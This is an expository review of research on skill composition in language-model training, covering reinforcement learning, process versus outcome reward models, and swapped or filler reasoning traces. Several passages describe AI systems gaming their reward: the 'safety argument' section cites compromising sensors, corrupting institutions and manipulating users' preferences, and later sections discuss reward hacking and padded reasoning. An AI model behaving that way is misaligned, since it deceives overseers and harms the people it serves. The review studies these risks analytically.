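All three studies used versions of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that gives the model several attempts at each problem and makes the above-average ones more likely. If every attempt fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

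1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Yuan and colleagues used 16 attempts per problem. Their first-stage model already solved about 5 percent of three-function problems and presumably more of the two-function problems it trained on. Even at a 5 percent success rate, 56 percent of groups of 16 would contain a success. By contrast, Ma and Anand's single-step model found no correct program in 512 attempts at each of 500 depth-2 tasks. Their better model succeeded at most once in 2,048 attempts on depth-3 tasks, so even with 64 attempts per problem, only about 3 percent of groups would contain a success for it to learn from.

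The same explanation may apply to the made-up arithmetic. The reward stage there began with three-part problems, whereas the string models began with pairs. A model that had never solved a two-part problem may have had almost no chance of solving a three-part one. Reward on two-part problems might have let it start learning, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, give a more exact condition. They consider a model that already has every operation it needs and only has to choose which one to use at each step. Let A mean that it chooses a particular operation at a particular step. Its advantage is

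ρ = P(success | A) / P(success | not A)

and the expected change in the model's preference for that operation is proportional to

P(A | success) × (1 − P(A)) × (1 − 1/ρ)

The sign of the last factor determines whether training makes the right first operation more or less likely. Suppose attempts that start with the right operation succeed 10 percent of the time, and the others succeed 2 percent of the time. Then ρ is 5 and the last factor is 0.8, so training makes the right operation more likely. But suppose the model is so bad at the later steps that attempts starting with the right operation succeed only 1 percent of the time, while the others still succeed by luck 2 percent of the time. Then ρ is 0.5 and the factor is −1, so training makes the right operation less likely. The same task can therefore be learnable from one base model and not from another.

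Barzilai and colleagues prove that training finds the correct chain in a number of updates that grows with the square of its length, provided the right operation has a clear enough advantage at every step. Their model learns the choice at each position separately, so the proof does not establish whether it could solve a new chain. The model also trains only on successful attempts, which makes the method closer to rejection fine-tuning than to GRPO. The theory therefore can't explain why those two methods gave such different results on strings.

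Rare success does not fully explain the results for the grid programs either. Instead of rewarding only correct outcomes, Ma and Anand also tried giving partial credit to wrong programs that contained a correct intermediate result. The share of attempts earning this credit rose from 18 to 36 percent, but the model did not solve detectably more tasks. This was a single run, and a different reward for intermediate steps might work better.

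### Following a plan or finding one

The two tasks also differ in what the model must learn. A string problem names its functions and shows their order, so a model that learns to work through every function in the expression can use that method on all such problems. In the grid task, the model must discover which primitives to use. There are 14,161 ordered pairs of the 119 primitives, although many can't be combined. Learning that one task needs a rotation and a stretch may not help with another that needs cropping and recoloring.

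This difference could explain Ma and Anand's results when they rewarded their model only on depth-2 tasks, which was their closest match to the string experiment. The share of tasks it solved on the first attempt rose from 2% to 11%, but the share it solved within 64 attempts fell from 24% to 18%. The model apparently became more reliable on tasks it could sometimes solve, but lost some of the variety in its attempts that had helped it solve others. They stopped this run after 373 of 3,500 planned steps, so it does not show what longer training would do.

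The string models learned all 25 functions in their first stage, before they had to combine any, but the single-step grid examples covered only 17 of the 52 primitives in the depth-2 programs. Some of the others could not have appeared in single-step examples, because every task turns one grid into another and a primitive such as width returns a number. The depth-2 examples therefore taught new primitives as well as how to combine them.

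Ma and Anand argue that unfamiliar primitives do not explain the result. After training with 100 depth-2 examples, the model solved 25.1 percent of tasks whose outer primitive had appeared in single-step training and 13.2 percent of the others. This is evidence that familiarity helps, but it does not show whether the model learned to combine primitives or learned the inner primitives it was missing. For a closer comparison with the string experiment, the model would have to learn every primitive first, with only the combinations held back.

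The string models could also write up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning, while the grid models wrote only a short program. Ma and Anand tried adding automatically generated chains of thought to their worked examples, but neither of the two formats they tested helped. One format compared the input and output grids and explained each operation, and the other only described the program's operations in order.

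| Form of the worked examples | 100 depth-2 examples | 250 depth-2 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Program only | 20.4 | 32.8 |
| Comparison of grids, then program | 12.4 | 23.0 |
| Description of operations, then program | 12.6 | 25.6 |

The models learned to produce the explanations, but they often misread the grids or described one primitive and then used another. A few hundred examples may have been too few to learn how the explanation relates to the program. More detailed step prediction hurt in this case, but the explanations came from templates that already had the correct program, so they did not show how to search for one or recover from a wrong guess.

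### Training on parts and training on wholes

The positive and negative results agree that practicing skills separately is often not enough for a model to learn to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025), which uses a set of mathematics problems to test generalization, provides further evidence from models trained with reward on pairs of skills, but never on a problem that needed both. The models often scored above 69 percent on each skill but almost always failed to combine the two. The exceptions involved closely related skills. Yuan and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to training that gives a model no reason to combine its skills.

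He and colleagues found that training models on single operations barely helped with composed tasks. Training on composed tasks for the same number of training steps substantially improved performance on those tasks and maintained or improved performance on single operations. For the list [1, 2, 3], a single-operation task might be to insert 4 at position 2, giving [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed task might go on to delete the first number and insert 5 at position 1, giving [2, 5, 4, 3]. The researchers found the same asymmetry in models from three families.

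One reason is that training on composed operations includes states that training on single operations may leave out. A model working through a long chain has to operate on lists it has changed itself, and any mistake carries over to the next operation. It also has to switch between operations, which training on single operations never requires.

The gap was largest for segment trees, a data structure built by solving separate parts of a list and merging the results. All the models were almost perfect at single operations, but the accuracy of the model trained only on those operations quickly fell to near zero on whole trees as the trees grew. Training on composed operations worked much better, though accuracy still dropped sharply with size. To build a segment tree, the model has to find and combine results from different parts of its earlier work, whereas in a chain it mostly needs the latest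 result.

*Composition-RL* (2026) describes making composed problems by joining existing mathematics problems so that the answer to the first is needed to solve the second. The table shows average accuracy on chains of three problems for models trained with rewards on either the original problems or chains of two.

| Model size (parameters) | Original problems | Chains of two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3 | 69.4 |
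| 8 billion | 46.4 | 73.7 |
| 14 billion | 70.1 | 80.4 |
| 30 billion | 58.5 | 78.4 |

The models trained on chains of two also improved on standard tests, so they had learned more than the format of a linked problem. *Composition-RL* calls the method "implicit process supervision", because a model normally needs the correct first answer to earn the final reward. The method still uses outcome reward, with no separate score for the first answer. All of these models could already solve many three-problem chains without composed training, so the results fit the view that reward extends an existing ability.

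### Chains and trees

Chaining is only one way to combine functions. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) criticize studies that treat it as the only way, including the string-function study. They used the arithmetic game Countdown because its solutions form trees of different shapes. For example, 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24 divides one number by an expression made from the other three, while (A + B) × (C − D) multiplies two expressions made from two numbers each.

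The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with reward on puzzles with three and four numbers. The models showed length generalization, solving 68 to 75 percent of five-number puzzles and 41 to 45 percent of six-number puzzles within 32 attempts. To test recombination separately, the researchers removed every training puzzle built on the pattern A ÷ B + C, including the four-number versions. The smallest model still learned to use the pattern, first with three numbers and then with four. Before training, it could write such expressions but rarely used them in puzzles that needed them, even with far more attempts than training allowed. It therefore learned from reward when to use a pattern that it had not practiced in this training.

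Some shapes were much harder than others. The table shows how often the model's expressions with division at the top were correct on four-number puzzles.

| Numbers on each side of the division | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two and two | 88 | 85 | 91 |
| Three and one | 77 | 77 | 83 |
| One and three | 61 | 76 | 80 |

Models learned the balanced shapes first. Park and colleagues think that expressions with the larger part on the right are hardest because the model writes from left to right. For 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), it must write "8 ÷" before the part that makes this a good choice. The difference is small in the larger models, and when subtraction was the top-level operation, the largest model did slightly better with the larger part on the right. Supervised fine-tuning on the same task produced a different order of learning, so the difficulty comes partly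 from the training method.

These results affect how much we can conclude about reuse in general from the string experiment. Training on chains of two functions prepared the model for chains of three and four, which have the same shape. But a model might learn to build segment trees or solve unbalanced Countdown puzzles only if its training includes those shapes.

### What reward adds to imitation

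Other studies support the finding that reward can generalize better than imitation when the model has something to build on. He and colleagues used a program to write worked solutions to their composed data-structure tasks. Models that imitated these did well on problems of the training size but much worse on larger ones, where models trained with reward held up better. This comparison is different from the one on strings, because here the imitated solutions followed fixed templates instead of coming from the model itself.

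*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) examines why rejection fine-tuning falls behind. The researchers pretrained a transformer on chains of simple rules that replace some symbols with others, so they knew everything it had seen and could check each step it wrote. When rewarded only for the final answer, the model first got better at single replacements. It then learned to do several in one step, either by merging a sequence of replacements into one or by making independent replacements at the same time, and it reused these larger steps in other problems.

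Rejection fine-tuning improved the model early but then leveled off. It explored at least as much as reinforcement learning, but many of the new steps it produced were invalid shortcuts. When a solution with an invalid step reaches the right answer, rejection fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate that step. Reinforcement learning can also reward such steps, but in these experiments the model trained with it concentrated on valid ones. This also depended on pretraining, which had to organize the rules into procedures for simplifying an expression, not just give the model experience with each rule.

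Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3 4B, which they trained to simplify Boolean circuits, networks of logical operations such as AND and OR. After training with reward, the model found within 16 attempts valid compressed solutions that the starting model rarely found in 1,024. The larger steps also worked with new variables and in one type of problem that had never required them in training.

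Kong and colleagues propose using supervised fine-tuning to cover all the separate operations and concentrating reinforcement learning on combinations that the worked examples leave out. They also found that models trained on traces with several operations can generalize better than models trained on each operation alone, which agrees with the data-structure results. In tasks like the grid programs, a model that knows only single steps never finds a solution to reward, so the supervised stage would probably have to include some combinations too.

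## Rewarding each step in mathematical reasoning

When all of a model's attempts fail, outcome reward gives it nothing to learn from, but step reward can still give credit for the correct lines. In mathematics, a process reward model usually scores the steps. Its scores can be used to choose among solutions that another model has already written, or as rewards for training that model. Only training could teach the other model new skills, but the best-known results come from choosing among finished solutions.

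### How a process reward model works

A process reward model reads a problem and the solution so far, and estimates the probability that the latest step is correct. It learns from solutions whose steps are each labeled correct or incorrect. Uesato and colleagues had people mark the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that states something false or that would have to be undone to reach the right answer. They treated the steps before the mistake as correct, and the mistake and all later steps as incorrect. Process reward models are usually compared with outcome reward models, which learn only from whether a solution's final answer was right.

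To score a whole solution, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiplied the step probabilities:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Multiplying step probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.90 gives a score of 0.25, so one doubtful step can give a whole solution a low score. Multiplication also slightly favors short solutions, since five steps rated 0.95 score 0.77 and ten score 0.60. Using the lowest step probability as the score instead made little difference in the paper's tests.

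In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N solutions to a problem and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Uesato and colleagues instead used a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Suppose two solutions that give the answer 12 score 0.5 and 0.4, and one that gives 14 scores 0.7. Best-of-N picks 14, while the weighted vote picks 12, by 0.9 to 0.7.

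Step scores can also guide training. Uesato and colleagues had the model write 96 candidates for each step, kept the one with the highest score, continued from there, and fine-tuned the model on the finished solutions. Newer methods add the scores to GRPO. In one version, described in *ScalePRM* (2025), the text of step k gets the credit

Aₖ = Σⱼ (rⱼ − μ) / σ, summed over step k and all later steps

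where rⱼ is the score of step j, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the step scores across all attempts. This credit has a weight of 0.2, and a judgment of the whole solution has a weight of 0.8.

### A wrong step that reaches the right answer

Uesato and colleagues give an example from a model trained with outcome reward. A man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The model first calculated 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", calculated 6 × 2 = 12, and gave 12 as its answer, which is correct.

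Outcome reward gives all three lines full credit. The step labels are 1, 0 and 0, because everything after the first mistake counts as incorrect. If μ and σ are both 0.5, the three terms in the formula above are +1, −1 and −1, and the lines receive credits of −1, −2 and −1. Training therefore discourages the faulty line most, but it also discourages the correct line before it.

All the arithmetic in this solution is correct, so a program that checked only the calculations would accept it. The model may have multiplied by 2 for the right reason but explained it badly, or it may have learned to multiply whatever numbers appear in the question. The label doesn't show which of these happened. Uesato and colleagues warn that a written trace may not represent a model's internal reasoning.

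### Early results on answers and steps

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter language model. The model wrote 96 solutions for each problem, and a vote or a reward model selected one. The last column of the table shows how often annotators found a faulty step in a solution whose final answer was right. All figures are percentages.

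| How the model learned | How it selected a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitating written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Outcome reward | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitating written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitating written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
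| Imitation, then training on step scores | Process reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |
| Imitation, then training on outcome-model scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |

Models that imitated written solutions got about as many answers right as models trained with outcome reward, but made far fewer reasoning errors. This is mostly evidence for step prediction. The process reward model did barely better than the outcome reward model, by about two of the 200 solutions that annotators checked.

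The outcome reward model did so well because it had apparently learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but the outcome labels it had trained on only 77 percent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier than working out the answer internally. They caution that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps are less likely to make the result wrong.

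The study's only out-of-distribution test used pre-algebra problems from MATH, which none of the models had trained on. Every model got 60 to 70 percent of them wrong, with no noticeable trend by type of supervision. So the models that made fewer faulty steps on familiar problems did not do noticeably better on these new ones.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues found a much larger advantage for process reward models, using a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. People labeled each step as positive, negative or neutral. They mostly saw wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly, which reveal its mistakes. In smaller experiments, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

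With 1,860 solutions to choose from, the process reward model picked a correct one for 78.2 percent of 500 test problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions. Because the two models were trained on different data, Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which they changed only the labels. Training on step labels still gave better results, at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues suggest that Uesato and colleagues saw little difference between the two kinds of training because they had few step labels.

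They also tested the reward models on exams released after the language model's pretraining data was collected. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with 100 solutions to choose from. The AP exams are for US high school students, and the AMC exams are mathematics competitions.

| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
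| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |
| All | 234 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 72.9 |

The step labels came from mathematics problems, yet the process reward model also helped with chemistry and physics. This is some evidence that skill at checking solutions transfers. But Lightman and colleagues never trained the model that wrote the solutions on the reward model's scores, so the step labels could not have given it any new skills. Neither study tested combinations of skills held out from training. Both measured whether answers were correct, and Uesato and colleagues also measured whether steps were correct.

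Qwen3 4B, a small model released in 2025, has since surpassed these scores, solving 89.1 percent of the same 500 MATH problems without choosing among many solutions.

### The safety argument

Some researchers wanted to reward steps for reasons other than accuracy. In *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) of Ought, an AI research organization, argue that a system trained on outcomes will eventually have an incentive to game how people measure those outcomes. If compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution is the easiest way to get a high score, a capable enough system will do it. They would rather build systems from steps that people understand, and judge each step by whether there is good reason to think it works.

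Stuhlmüller and Byun model their approach on ordinary engineering. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, although nobody had watched many similar telescopes unfold. Stuhlmüller and Byun think their approach would let AI help with long-range forecasting and policy, where outcomes arrive too late to train on. It requires breaking long tasks into short ones that are meaningful on their own, which is close to requiring reusable skills. They admit that the history of machine learning favors training whole systems on their results, which usually improves those results and gradually makes the parts harder to understand.

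Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant rewarded for users' total satisfaction, which could gain by steering users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action when it happens, a later change in the users' preferences doesn't increase the reward for the action that caused it. This protection works only if people can recognize bad actions when they see them and don't judge actions by their results.

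Safety measures often make a system less capable, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues argue that step supervision has a negative alignment tax, because it also improved accuracy. But mathematics is a favorable case, since wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers. The safety argument mainly concerns tasks where a bad step, such as manipulating a user, improves the measured outcome, and neither experiment included such a task.

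### How much outcomes reveal about steps

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that outcome data can be nearly as informative as step data. Their method looks for step rewards whose sum matches the total reward of each solution in the data. It can then give these estimated rewards to any algorithm that needs step rewards. With N solutions of H steps each, the estimate of how well a model π performs has an error of at most a constant times

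H^(3/2) × √(C log(|R| / δ) / N)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here |R| is the number of possible reward functions under consideration, which must include the true one. C measures coverage. For each situation and step, it compares how often π takes that step there with how often the model that produced the data did, and C is the largest such ratio.

Suppose a solution has ten steps with two options each. The data come from random choices, while π always takes the first option. If a situation is defined only by the step number, the ratio is at most 2, because the first option has probability 1 under π and 1/2 in the data. Earlier analyses compared the probabilities of whole solutions, which gives a ratio of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Replacing 1,024 with 2 cuts the number of solutions needed by a factor of 512.

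This saving depends on different routes leading to the same situation. A language model's situation is normally all the text so far, which includes every earlier choice, so by the last step the ratio is 1,024 again. Guarantees for learning from step rewards usually depend on the same coverage measure, so the comparison still holds, but neither guarantee would help much. The bound also covers only how much data is needed, and an algorithm that uses the data well may be hard to find.

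The theorem also assumes that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards. In the face mask problem, the final answer earns full marks and doesn't reflect the false statement about days, so no amount of such data would reveal that statement. The estimated rewards reflect how much a step contributes to the outcome, and a step may contribute without being true. The theorem is therefore compatible with the 2022 results, in which outcome training gave similar answers but more faulty steps.

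Jia and colleagues also show how to turn outcomes into step rewards when a model can continue a solution many times from any point. The reward for a step should be its advantage, the amount by which it changes the chance of success. A step that raises this chance from 40 to 70 percent gets a reward of 0.3. Using the 70 percent as the reward can lead to worse results. Neither reward requires labeled steps, but the safety argument no longer applies, because a step that helps a wrong solution pass the final check also raises the measured chance of success.

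*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives practical evidence that outcomes contain information about steps. It describes a model that writes out its reasoning, labels each step of a solution and then predicts whether the answer is right. Although only the prediction about the answer earned a reward, the model also got better at judging steps.

### Why DeepSeek abandoned step rewards

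The most influential case against process reward models came from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model rewarded for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training, without any reward for individual steps.

DeepSeek lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. It found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. DeepSeek also concluded that a learned reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds ways to score well without reasoning well. Retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computation and complicates the process.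 DeepSeek still considered process reward models good at ranking finished solutions, which is how Lightman and colleagues used theirs. It gives no figures to support these reasons, and notes that its failures do not prove the method can't work.

In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) use worked steps without judging any of them. They show the model the beginning of a correct solution, reward it for finishing correctly, and reveal less as it improves. In one task, the model had to write 16 pairs of bits, with the second bit in each pair depending on everything before it. A model that guesses succeeds about once in 65,536 attempts, but half the time if it is shown all but the last pair. Llama 3.2 1B learned the task this way from 1,024 examples in under 700 rounds of training. Supervised fine-tuning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning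 taught it only the format. The method did not help models already tuned to follow instructions, or models whose pretraining had covered most of the problem types.

### Whether step rewards now help in training

The strongest evidence from 2026 comes from *PRIME*, which compares a reward for the answer alone with one that also requires valid reasoning. The second reward raised average accuracy from 37.1 to 41.7 percent for Qwen3 8B and from 43.2 to 47.1 percent for Qwen3 14B. On the 2024 AIME, the 8B model improved from 21.0 to 29.6 percent. *PRIME* attributes the gain to the fact that answer-only reward also reinforces lucky guesses. A much larger language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged the reasoning, so the gain may depend on having a strong judge. The reward also applies to the reasoning as a whole, so the result doesn't show that scoring each step separately is better.

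Step scores seem to work best when they are adjusted using the outcome. According to *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), unadjusted scores can reward fluent solutions that are wrong. Its method corrects for the judge's general bias in favor of wrong solutions and gives less weight to unstable scores. The method consistently improved first-attempt accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks, and tests without the corrections showed that adding step scores alone did not explain the gains.

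Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, report a larger effect in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B. For each GSM8K problem, they compared the model's calculations with those in a reference solution and rewarded the model for the share that matched. The table shows accuracy on all 1,319 test problems and the share of solutions with valid reasoning in a sample of 45.

| Reward | Correct answers (%) | Valid reasoning (%) |
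|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7 | 22 |
| 90 percent steps, 10 percent answer | 61.1 | 60 |
| Answer only | 53.8 | 40 |

Rewarding only steps gave the most right answers but the least valid reasoning, the opposite of what the 2022 results would suggest. The model wrote about six more steps than the reference solutions, often repeating itself or contradicting an earlier line. Each matching calculation was rewarded whether or not it fitted the argument, and a penalty for very long solutions did not prevent the padding. Adding a small reward for the answer largely fixed the problem, at least in this small sample. The accuracy gain may come partly from the reference solutions, which gave the step reward information that the answer-only reward lacked.

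Other researchers have tried to avoid hacking by replacing the learned judge with programs. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives a check for each primitive from its declared inputs and outputs. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) uses a program to check the equations in mathematical solutions and rerun tests on code. It doesn't score steps that lack a suitable check, which partly avoids DeepSeek's problem of judging every step. But such checks cover only what a program can verify, so the equation 6 × 2 = 12 would pass even if the model gave a wrong reason for it.

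### Rewarding named skills

The steps in these experiments are lines or calculations, which may not correspond to skills. Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *SCRIBE*, reward larger units. They have a language model split solutions into subgoals and name the main skill each one requires. They then group similar subgoals and write a "skill prototype" for each group. This short guide leaves out the details of particular problems and states when the skill applies, how it normally proceeds, which mistakes are common and how to score it from 0 to 3.

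One prototype covers drawing a conclusion from a bound. For example, if a whole number c must be less than 44.75, the solution should state that c is at most 44. A solution that stops at 44.75 scores 2. The library began with 418 prototypes for mathematics and 472 for using tools such as web search, and the researchers updated it every 1,000 training steps. During training, a small model matches each subgoal to a prototype, and GPT-5 mini uses the guide to score the subgoal.

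The table shows results for Qwen3 4B on the 500 MATH problems, the 2025 AIME and a set of tool-use tasks. The weight is the share of the reward that comes from skills, and the rest comes from the final answer.

| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1 | 43.3 | 33.0 |
| Ordinary step rewards | 92.3 | 51.7 | 44.6 |
| Skill rewards, weight 0.1 | 92.1 | 51.7 | 33.3 |
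| Skill rewards, weight 0.3 | 95.8 | 63.3 | 51.3 |
| Skill rewards, weight 0.5 | 91.0 | 51.7 | 36.1 |
| Skill rewards, weight 0.7 | 82.7 | 33.4 | 29.9 |

Skill rewards clearly beat ordinary step rewards at a weight of 0.3. At 0.1 and 0.5, they did no better in mathematics and much worse with tools, and at 0.7 the model ended up worse than before training. Jiang and Ferraro compared the weights on the same benchmarks they used for their main results, so the best score probably overstates the benefit on new problems. They did not try a weight of zero, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the final-answer reward.

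Jiang and Ferraro also measured how often the model completed individual subgoals and how well it could tell workable plans from unworkable ones. In mathematics, subgoal success rose from 78.2 to 87.6 percent and the planning score rose from 85.1 to 88.9, although the training did not reward planning. Subgoal success improved before planning did, which they take as a sign that mastering skills leads to better planning. The order fits that explanation, but the same training could also have improved both without one causing the other.

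None of their main experiments tests the model on held-out combinations of skills. The judge reuses the prototypes, applying the same guide to many problems, but this doesn't show that the model has a matching set of reusable skills. Their labels would make it fairly easy to test held-out combinations. Researchers could remove every training problem that needs a certain pair of prototypes, keep problems that need only one of the two, and then test the model on problems that need both.

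## Training on steps that are wrong or irrelevant

If step prediction works by teaching a model the operations in its traces, false or unrelated steps should remove the benefit. In the string task, researchers could pair the problem "abc" with "xxyyzz", the doubled string from another problem, and keep the correct answer, "ccbbaa". The loss on this example is

−log p(xxyyzz | x) − log p(ccbbaa | x, xxyyzz)

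The wrong string contains no information about the answer, so the model has to double and reverse "abc" internally, as it would if trained on answers alone. If models trained this way do as well as models trained on true traces, the gain from true traces can't come from learning the operations those traces describe. The test also needs a third model, trained only on answers, because a false trace might mislead a model as well as fail to help it.

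### Mazes paired with the wrong search

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, ran this test on mazes. Each maze is a grid of 30 × 30 cells, some of them walls, and the model has to write a series of moves from a start cell to a goal. Any legal route counts as correct, even if it isn't the shortest. The traces record a search by A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, which gives each cell it reaches the score

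f = g + h

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. If the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5), the neighboring cell (1, 4) has g = 1 and h = 2, for a score of 3, while (1, 2) scores 5. A* always explores the cell with the lowest score next. The trace has a "create" line for each cell the search adds to its list of candidates and a "close" line for each cell it explores.

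Because the rules of A* are exact, a program can check every line of a trace. It replays the search and rejects the trace at the first illegal step, such as entering a wall or closing a cell that isn't on the list. It also rejects a trace if its route differs from the one in the model's answer.

The researchers trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes. For the swapped version, they shuffled the traces among the mazes, so each maze kept its own correct route but was paired with the search trace from a different maze. The table shows the percentage of new mazes solved.

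| Training mazes | Traces | Loop-free mazes | Long corridors | Random walls | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Loop-free | True | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Loop-free | Swapped | 83.3 | 52.6 | 0.2 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | True | 40.8 | 19.9 | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 29.0 | 89.1 | 95.4 |

Swapped traces worked about as well as true ones for the models trained on loop-free mazes, and much better for those trained on random walls. They also did better in a second pair of random-wall models with different starting weights. The gain over answer-only training therefore can't come from learning to search the maze in the question. But a swapped trace is still a correct A* search of another maze, with neighboring cells and costs that add up, so practice with such traces might help a model write legal routes.

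In a smaller experiment on loop-free mazes, mixing the two kinds of trace lowered accuracy. It fell as the share of swapped traces rose, reaching 60 percent when three quarters were swapped, but recovered when all of them were. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that it matters more for traces to be consistent than to be correct. The drop may also mean that models rely on correct traces when they can, and do worse when some of those traces are unreliable.

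The researchers describe the link between correct traces and correct answers as weak, but its strength depends on the problems. When the model trained on loop-free mazes solved a new one, its trace was valid 97.7 percent of the time. In a separate test, models trained on searches of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 67.8 percent of new mazes in that range, and 87.9 percent of the correct routes had valid traces. On searches of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, the models solved 16.2 percent of mazes, and 51.8 percent of the correct routes had valid traces.

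Outcome reward could also weaken the link between correct routes and valid traces. It raised the true-trace model's accuracy on random walls from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, but the share of its correct routes with valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent.

### Dots instead of steps

A swapped trace still gives the model extra tokens, and each one lets it do more computation. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) isolated this effect by replacing the trace with a row of dots. Its main task gives the model a list of numbers and asks whether any three of them have digits that add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. The numbers 10, 73 and 27 qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10.

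A transformer with 34 million parameters, tested on lists of 12 three-digit numbers, got 66 percent right when it answered immediately, which is little better than guessing. It got 100 percent right with dots before the answer. However, half of its training examples contained real working that listed the sums of pairs of numbers, and models trained only on dots did no better than models that answered immediately. Models also failed to learn to use the dots on lists of 12 or 14 numbers when each step of the working in their training examples depended on earlier results, probably because a network has to compute across the dots in parallel.

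The dots therefore replaced the written steps at test time, but they did not replace step supervision in training. This is some evidence for a reusable skill, since the model apparently learned to add pairs from written examples and could then do so without writing the sums. By contrast, Nye and colleagues found that addition scratchpads did not improve direct answers. Their models had no extra tokens to compute with, whereas the models that used dots had these tokens and had also been trained with them.

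Dots can't replace every trace, because a dot carries no result for later steps to use.

Large pretrained models can now benefit from meaningless filler tokens without special training. Pfau and colleagues cite tests from 2023 in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did not benefit from them. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's accuracy at adding two recalled facts from 27.3 to 35.6 percent. Filler also raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on a two-step question about letters from 61 to 70 percent. The filler helped only when it came after the question, as one would expect if the models used it to work on the problem.

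Extra computation may explain part of the maze result, but training on swapped traces alone worked and training on dots alone did not. Valmeekam and colleagues did not train a maze model on dots, so the cause is still unclear.

### Word problems with swapped traces

Maze search repeats one procedure, so there is little to recombine. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) applied the same test to artificial word problems that chain different calculations. One problem asks how many organs there are in a salt marsh. The model has to work out the number of manatees in the marsh and the number of organs in each, multiply them, and ignore a sentence about walruses.

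The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. Besides swapping traces, they scrambled the words and numbers in the first part of some traces. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. A model that always answered zero would be right about 15 percent of the time.

| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
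|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10 percent of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30 percent of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Here, training on swapped traces was worse than training on no traces. The average of 81.7 percent is high only because many of the problems are short. On problems with 15 operations, the model trained on swapped traces did little better than always answering zero. Models needed true traces to solve problems longer than those in training. This is strong evidence that the content of the steps matters when a task requires a long chain of different results.

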